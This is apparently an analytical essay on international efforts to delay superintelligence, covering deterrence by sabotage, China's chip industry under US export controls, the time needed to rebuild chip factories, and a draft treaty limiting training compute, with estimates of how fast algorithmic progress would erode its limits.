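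Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the defender could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. A state that isn't confident of stopping the project has less reason to risk a nuclear power's response. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also point out that a state that gives in to the threat halts its own AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the threat were carried out. So it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

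The simulation supports these objections if the defender cares only about getting superintelligence eventually. But a state in a race also cares about getting it first. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a delay of one to five years would be enough to reverse that order if the attacker's own programme survived. It is doubtful that China's would, because China depends on imported chips and would probably face an American counterattack. Even where the threat works, it protects the balance of power between the two states. The world gains little time if the other side overtakes the leader and builds superintelligence itself.

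In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will attack and delay the American programme by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. Delaney thinks that whether the restraint then lasts for years or decades depends on whether each side can verify that the other is complying.

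In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that ignores the threat must spend money and effort protecting its project, which slows the project down, and by refusing to negotiate it warns others of its intentions. They expect most governments to prefer a deal. The threat is meant to hold off a dangerous race "for some years", until the two sides have inspections and an agreement they can enforce.

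This answers much of the criticism about delay, since a few years may be enough to negotiate. But the deterrent still has to work during those years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to intervene when a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, and they cite projections that superintelligence would then be months or years away. Abecassis thinks the process might be too fast for any response. Using the threat to obtain inspections is also circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that espionage and gradual escalation can make up for the lack of inspections at first.

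Both sides would also have to remain vulnerable. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that AI may come to need fewer chips or move to better-protected sites, but suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that each can still disable the other's. Rivals would have to trust each other a good deal to accept this. The simulation's author fears that an actual attack would destroy that trust and push the surviving projects into protected military facilities, where safety researchers would benefit less from the extra time.

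Abecassis would move the threshold much earlier, to the point when advanced chips are made or gathered in large numbers in data centres. Other states could see a violation more easily at that stage and would have longer to respond. In the simulation, an attack on production also has its greatest effect then. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and agree to do so before anyone had built the systems they feared.

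## China's chip industry under export controls

An attack on chip factories delays AI for as long as the victim takes to replace them. Nobody has destroyed a leading chip factory, so the best evidence on replacement comes from China, whose chipmakers have spent years trying to make what the United States and its allies will no longer sell them. China is more capable of this than most countries. Its government set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and the main state investment fund is looking to spend $48 billion in its latest round.

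### What the United States withheld

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML builds, print the finest patterns. In 2019, the US government pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one to China, and none has entered the country since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese factories rely on the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, focus the light through a layer of water.

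In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export rules to foreign companies that used American technology to make chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei, which then lost access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. In *Where the Chips Fall*, the think tank CSIS says officials also withheld the components China would need to build such tools itself.

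The department has revised the rules repeatedly since then. Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the 2022 limits, so in October 2023 officials changed how they measured performance. In December 2024 they extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more tools and 140 Chinese organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2025 they issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the next administration dropped in May.

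Some revisions loosened the controls. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had restricted that spring, in return for 15% of the proceeds. It also lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended for a year a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). The controls have needed constant attention from officials, who had to write a new rule to counter each workaround and sometimes traded rules away for something else.

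### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips with "7 nm-class" processes. The number is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more closely packed transistors. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm. SMIC reached 7 nm without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography by multipatterning, which means printing a single circuit layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure raises the cost and the chance of error.

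*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made with its newest process, N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than those of foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has also tried 5 nm production, but the yield (the share of chips that work) is apparently too low to be viable.

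Yields were low even at 7 nm. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a year in which Nvidia sold millions.

SMIC has since reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, although that figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes. Huawei has brought its next AI processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the same newspaper. But faster design helps little without the capacity to manufacture the chips, and Liang and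 Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it planned to start regular production within two months, but Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT must make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

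In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Because of the shortage, Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT accelerator card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Memory has been scarce outside China too, so the controls are probably only part of the reason.

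### Replacing the lithography machines

SMIC cannot expand its 7 nm production much without more immersion lithography machines, and the Dutch government controls the supply. Chinese manufacturers have started making their own. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), they plan to ship about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and at 20 a year its manufacturers would need nine years to match that number.

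The Chinese machines are also much less advanced. Tom's Hardware compares the best of them, made by Yuliangsheng, with a machine ASML designed in 2008. SMIC may be able to use the Yuliangsheng machine for 28 nm chips by 2027, but getting below 10 nm would take a redesign and several more years. Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines. One executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to switch one on in its factory. Without testing, toolmakers cannot find out what goes wrong in production.

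China's progress on EUV is at an earlier stage. In 2025 a government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype using parts from old ASML machines and help from former ASML employees. It can produce EUV light, but nobody has made a working chip with it. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a light source claimed to have 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The light source produces 15 watts, whereas chipmakers needed about 250 watts from ASML's machines when they began using them in volume. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected that the announcement was partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its restrictions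 were pointless.

Chinese companies did better with other chipmaking tools than with lithography, which remained the critical constraint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 their market share rose by about eight percentage points in both dry etching machines, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer, and polishing machines.

The AI Futures Project used the history of ASML and the wider chip industry to forecast when China will overcome the lithography bottleneck. One method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year China started. The other matches China's best prototype to the old ASML machine it most resembles, then assumes China will take as long as ASML and TSMC did to get from that machine to mass production.

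| Chinese machines in large-scale use | Method | Starting year | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, for 7 nm chips | Whole industry's history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV, for 7 nm chips | Closest ASML machine | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5 nm chips | Whole industry's history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, for 5 nm chips | Closest ASML machine | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

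If these forecasts are right, China will have needed 18 to 25 years from the 2019 ban to replace the EUV machine, which would make the ban the longest-lasting denial in this case. But the forecasts rest on the history of a single company, ASML, and China has advantages ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip ASML's early attempts to make EUV light from xenon and start with droplets of tin. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and Chinese companies can hire its former staff. ASML, however, could draw on world-leading makers of lenses and lasers, and it worked closely with the most advanced chipmakers.

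Other forecasters expect faster progress. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 it would have entirely Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. Having pre-commercial EUV machines may mean little, because ASML had such machines for 13 years before chipmakers used them commercially. AI is a bigger uncertainty. The AI Futures Project expects it to help with software, simulation and experiments, but has not tried to estimate by how much. If AI systems can soon do most engineering work, forecasts based on how long human engineers took will probably underestimate the speed of China's progress.

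### What came from abroad

Much of China's apparent recovery depends on foreign equipment and chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML DUV machines that its companies stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. Many of Huawei's AI processors were not made in China. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for intermediaries who passed them to Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips, or five years of production at the rate Kessler gave Congress.

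Huawei's memory may come from a stockpile too. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese companies were hoarding Samsung's HBM in anticipation of the December controls. Downing notes that Huawei now ships HBM without naming the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Chinese.

Smugglers have also brought in finished chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* put the number of restricted chips already in China in 2023 at 40,000 to 50,000. Investigations since then have involved much larger amounts. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Assuming about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 300,000 chips, more than Kessler thought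 Huawei could make in 2025. It isn't known how many, if any, went to China.

Chinese companies could use the chips without smuggling them. Megaspeed also rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and the controls on physical exports did little to stop a Chinese developer from training a model there over the internet. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the department did not issue a rule on remote access until 16 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries. Exporters also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

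President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. Whatever the reason, two years passed between the start of the investigation and the new rule, and an enforcer trying to stop a secret AGI project might not have that long.

China can also buy some chips openly. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That includes the H200, at about 15,800, but not the newer B200, at about 36,000. A company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, so China could receive up to a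 third of the two countries' combined supply.

China has therefore rebuilt less than its AI industry's success suggests. Some of the shortfall is by choice, because Chinese companies that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia have less reason to wait for Huawei's.

### Rebuilding after worldwide destruction

A new chip factory, or fab, normally takes two to four years to build. John VerWey of CSET calculated in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that about 635 fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The most advanced fabs can take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

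The tools are harder to replace. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. Envisioning's *Domestic Chip Lithography Prototype* says each machine takes 18 months to build, though this figure is rough. ASML sold 44 in 2024. If an attacker destroyed 300 EUV machines but left ASML intact, replacing them at the 2024 rate would take almost seven years. The first new fabs could open well before then, and governments could reserve them for AI chips. The three-year stoppage in the earlier toy example is therefore plausible for an attack on fabs alone.

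If the attacker also destroyed ASML and its main suppliers, the delay would be much longer. China's experience is only a partial guide to that delay, because China has had help that nobody would have after worldwide destruction. SMIC prints its best chips on Dutch machines, and the Shenzhen prototype contains parts from ASML's suppliers and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Chinese companies produce less than 1% of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, for two common types of DUV lithography. Without foreign suppliers, China would have had to develop its own machines, parts and photoresist before it could make any advanced chips.

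But the world as a whole would start rebuilding with more knowledge than China had. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees' intimate knowledge of the technology. If an attack destroyed buildings but spared people, ASML's engineers could rebuild from their own designs, provided they did so before their tacit knowledge faded. They would also have eager customers. Chinese fabs avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, but a chipmaker with no alternative would have to test whatever machine was available and help its maker improve it.

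If the attack really were a one-time act, the rebuilders would have another advantage, because nobody would be trying to stop them. China's engineers have faced an opponent who keeps tightening the rules on parts, software and training. Scher and colleagues guess that a country starting from nothing would need a decade or more, which is between the time needed for an ordinary fab and the time China may need for EUV. That seems reasonable, though a wartime effort by the world's best engineers might take less time.

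Rebuilders might not need EUV. ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that China has imported in large numbers, can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning, and Huawei's processors show that 7 nm is good enough for AI. Chipmakers around the world use immersion machines for less advanced products, such as 28 nm chips for cars and household electronics. If an attacker struck only the fabs with EUV machines, other chipmakers could try to convert these older factories, as SMIC did. SMIC took about two or three years to get from 14 nm production to its first 7 nm chips, and its yields were poor for years afterwards. To prevent such conversions, the attacker would also have to destroy much of the industry that supplies ordinary electronics.

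### How far behind Chinese models are

China lags much less in AI models than in chipmaking. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed models. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap is probably wider.

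The export controls may have made it easier for China to become self-reliant in chips, by giving chipmakers such as SMIC a reason to buy Chinese tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance before the controls, but it also reports the complaint that the controls encourage China to develop technology it would otherwise buy. Industry observers quoted in the *Global Times* say that China's replacement of foreign chips is now irreversible, whether the United States tightens its rules or relaxes them.

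Defenders of the controls can answer that the gap would have been smaller without them. Nobody can check this directly, but the shortages of HBM and 7 nm capacity show that Chinese developers would buy more chips if they could. We should also expect a small lag even if the controls keep most of the world's chips out of China. The earlier formula for how long a survivor takes to catch up gives a lag of log 10 ÷ log g years for a follower with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the leader's chips, where g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. The lag would be eight months at the growth rate between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which was about 30-fold a year on the earlier assumption about algorithms, and a year if g were 10. With g at 30, Raschka's three months correspond to a 2.3-fold shortage of effective compute, and Epoch AI's six to seven months to a roughly sixfold one.

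The formula leaves out other ways of catching up, such as reading published research, training on a leading model's answers and renting the kind of chips its developer uses from data centres abroad, so it is hard to say how much of the lag is due to the controls. On balance the evidence favours defenders of the controls, because Chinese companies are visibly short of chips and seven years of effort have not produced a usable EUV machine.

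The export controls were meant to preserve an American lead, which isn't enough to prevent AGI. Chinese developers who are eight months behind would still reach it, eight months after American developers. While the controls were in place, American developers kept advancing and Chinese developers learned from them. Under a worldwide ban, nobody would be publishing better models to learn from, but Chinese developers would still have a large stock of chips, and every improvement in algorithms would let them do more with it.

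## A limit on training compute, and algorithms that need less of it

A worldwide ban on AGI development would have to restrict both existing chips and the research that lets people do more with them. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that tries to do both. Its central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could give a model that predates the agreement up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Many developers already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues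 would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computation unless they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared and monitored site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

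### Tracking, inspection and enforcement

The agreement has no end date, and most of it depends on people's ongoing work. Governments get 120 days to find every large cluster and move it to a declared site. After that, they must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors also track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

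Inference, which means running a finished model, remains legal, so inspectors at the data centres have to distinguish it from training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than inference, so the chips could still run models for users but would be of little use for training. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and somebody must keep checking that they stay off.

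Member states would rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to find hidden clusters, and would offer the whistleblowers asylum. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council would act by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

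Enforcement normally starts with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, members may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, but they must stop once the threat has gone. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members may still attack it after it leaves if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

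### How fast the limits would erode

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP after

log 100 ÷ log 3 = 4.2 years.

A run that the agreement now forbids would then be small enough to need no permission, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week.

The 16-chip limit would fail sooner if a developer ran the chips for longer. If each H100 runs at half its peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 5 × 10²³ in a year. That is half the forbidden amount, so after about eight months of algorithmic progress, a one-year run would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. With 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, it would take 15 months of progress. Either run would break the rules by passing 10²² FLOP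 within about two weeks, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

Matching today's 10²⁴ FLOP models would not be a disaster, because many such models already exist and Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they consider dangerous. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, would be more worrying. After 4.8 years of progress at the threefold rate, 16 H100s could do it in a one-year run.

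Larger hidden clusters would be a problem from the start. On the same assumptions, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, 1,000 in 12 days and 10,000 in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million in 2025.

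The agreement partly accounts for this erosion. Its technical body tests models from approved runs to see whether algorithms have improved, and its director can lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to agree to keep them lower. Better algorithms make small hidden clusters more dangerous because training takes less computation, and they make approved runs more dangerous because the same computation gives better results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these two effects separately.

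Lower limits can compensate for both, but they subject more people to inspection. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 after 2.5 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, likewise concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of computing from the start or keep expanding what they monitor. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

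### The evidence for the threefold rate

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a hundredfold reduction could take from 2.5 to 7.9 years.

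Historical data make it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more training compute, because the newest models were usually also the largest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimated total efficiency gain about tenfold, leaving roughly a twofold gain a year. Their own experiments and extrapolations account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

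The most recent estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which combines four measures into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the computation needed to run models, because the aim is to estimate how much research AI systems can do on a fixed number of chips. The three training measures alone average 1.9-fold a year, which would put the hundredfold reduction almost seven years away.

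All of these estimates could be too low for recent models, because most of the data cover only the first, longest stage of training. Developers now improve models a great deal afterwards, for example by training them to reason at length before answering. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes these later stages and estimates a rate of about 3.5-fold a year. It bases this on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. But the result depends on how much extra computation improves a model, which the paper estimates from only two model families.

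Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable round number for the recent past, though probably somewhat high for the first stage of training.

### Why prices fall faster

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the computation needed to train it. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

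If the training computation needed fell at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would shrink to 10²² in 1.8 years. But the 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price of inference, which also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers can even lower that price by using more computation in training. They train a small model, which is cheap to run, for much longer than would otherwise be economical, or train it on a large model's answers. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. A limit on training computation would prevent much of this extra training.

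Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for quality fell only about twofold a year over 2025 and 2026. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text.

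Falling prices matter more for models that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Their developers generally trained them on large clusters, so a limit on training could prevent new ones but could not stop people from using those already released.

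### Whether progress would slow without large experiments

The rates above come from years in which developers kept building bigger clusters, which the agreement would stop them from doing. Gundlach and colleagues think this could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because changes whose benefit grows with scale make up 88% of the gain they can account for, measured logarithmically. For instance, they estimate that the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor rises to 77-fold at the scale of 2017. Once developers had adopted the Transformer, every larger run increased that advantage, even if nobody invented anything that year.

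Developers who could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would get no more of this growth, because they already have whatever advantage the Transformer gives at that scale. Improvements that work equally well at every scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or 9% a year. Gundlach and colleagues cannot explain another 6.5-fold of the gain that Ho and colleagues measured. If all of that also came from such improvements, the rate would be about 30% a year.

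The choice of rate changes the answer from a few years to decades:

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Basis | Years until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does now | Years until a one-year run on 16 H100s does what 10²⁶ does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 5.0 | 5.8 |
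| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.3-fold | Scale-independent gains, including the unexplained part | 18 | 20 |
| 1.09-fold | Scale-independent gains only | 53 | 61 |

The last two rows probably make a ban look more effective than it would be. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and Patel and Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that these are now the main source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the change to reasoning models, which, by an estimate they cite, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation.

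A cluster of 16 H100s could reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in ten days, which is the scale the study uses for 2023. At that scale, the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor was already more than a hundredfold. An illegal laboratory could therefore test a new design at a size where that kind of advantage shows up clearly.

There is also evidence that researchers don't need much computation to find new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, catalogued 36 innovations that went into two leading models. Developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s. But the other half may include the most valuable ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with a large advantage at scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers limited to small tests might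 discard it.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought doubts that scale matters so much. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare each method with the one they used a few months earlier, their training runs have hardly grown in between, so growth in scale adds little to the measured gain. Davidson guesses that companies do measure it this way, and therefore expects software progress to slow only slightly when hardware stops growing. That would weaken a ban, because algorithms would keep improving at nearly the same rate. But Davidson is considering companies that keep their existing chips, whereas the agreement would limit them to training runs far smaller than today's.

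AI systems that do research could offset the loss of human researchers. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. Since then, as Tadepalli notes, companies have reported that AI is speeding up their research. If that is right, inspectors can no longer treat inference as harmless. They would have to check what the models are working on, which is much harder than checking whether a cluster is training.

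The agreement would probably slow algorithmic progress to well below threefold a year, but the limit on training compute alone is unlikely to provide a few decades of safety.

### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not make AI more capable in general.

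Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. The first is steady algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. The second is that a sudden advance could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77-fold would equal four years' progress, almost enough to close the gap between the agreement's two limits. The third is that somebody might develop a different kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, and a limit on chips would be useless against it.

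The first objection is that the ban would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers can work on a new approach without attracting attention. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to progress. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A watch list of today's best researchers would also not include a talented student who starts work ten years from now.

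Earlier attempts to control knowledge are only partly encouraging. Scher and colleagues note that the United States restricted cryptography through its arms-export rules until 1996, but the RSA method spread anyway. American law also treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether this is constitutional, but the government dropped the case. A similar law for AI would affect far more people, and someone would constantly have to decide which medical or industrial projects were making AI more capable in general.

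A ban on research into more efficient algorithms could still be very useful even if some people evaded it. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and readers for their papers, and the draft would take all three away from anyone working on forbidden methods. Inspectors would also check the code for every approved training run against a list of permitted techniques, so using an unfamiliar method would reveal that somebody had been doing forbidden research. If these measures slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the 10²⁴ limit would take about 18 years, instead of four, to erode by a factor of 100. There is therefore a strong case for restricting research if the goal is to halt AI for decades, even though governments could abuse the power to watch researchers.

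### Monitoring chips or dismantling them

Governments can prevent large training runs by removing the hardware or by monitoring its use. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because people could keep using existing AI services. Monitoring also gives countries a reason to join, since only members could keep their chips and buy new ones under supervision.

The disadvantage is that a government could break the agreement very quickly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in less than four months, on the assumptions used above. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Other governments could act sooner against an open breach, but they might have only a couple of weeks to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country's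 data centre. A breakout would take longer if the government first had to catch up on research that the ban had stopped.

Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other countries much more time to respond, perhaps the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest. They could begin with diplomacy and sanctions and still have years left if those failed. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they would look for factories and hidden chips instead of working out what millions of legal chips were doing.

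The decade of warning depends on algorithms staying much as they are. If algorithms improved threefold a year for ten years, a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²¹, and somebody who had hidden 16 H100s could do it in 30 hours. The same chips would need more than 80 years if algorithms improved by 9% a year. Destroying the chips therefore cannot replace restrictions on research. Somebody would also still have to search for hidden chips and be prepared to stop a country that started to rebuild.

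Scher and colleagues do not think the longer warning is clearly worth the loss of every AI chip. Keeping the chips is reasonable if inspections work and governments are willing to act within days, but a poor choice if governments usually argue for months before they use force. Some measures fall between keeping the chips and dismantling them all. The council could cap the number of new chips made each year, or members could put their main data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. Stopping production completely would reduce the number of working chips more slowly than dismantling them, since many existing chips would probably still work after a decade.

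### Chips that need a licence

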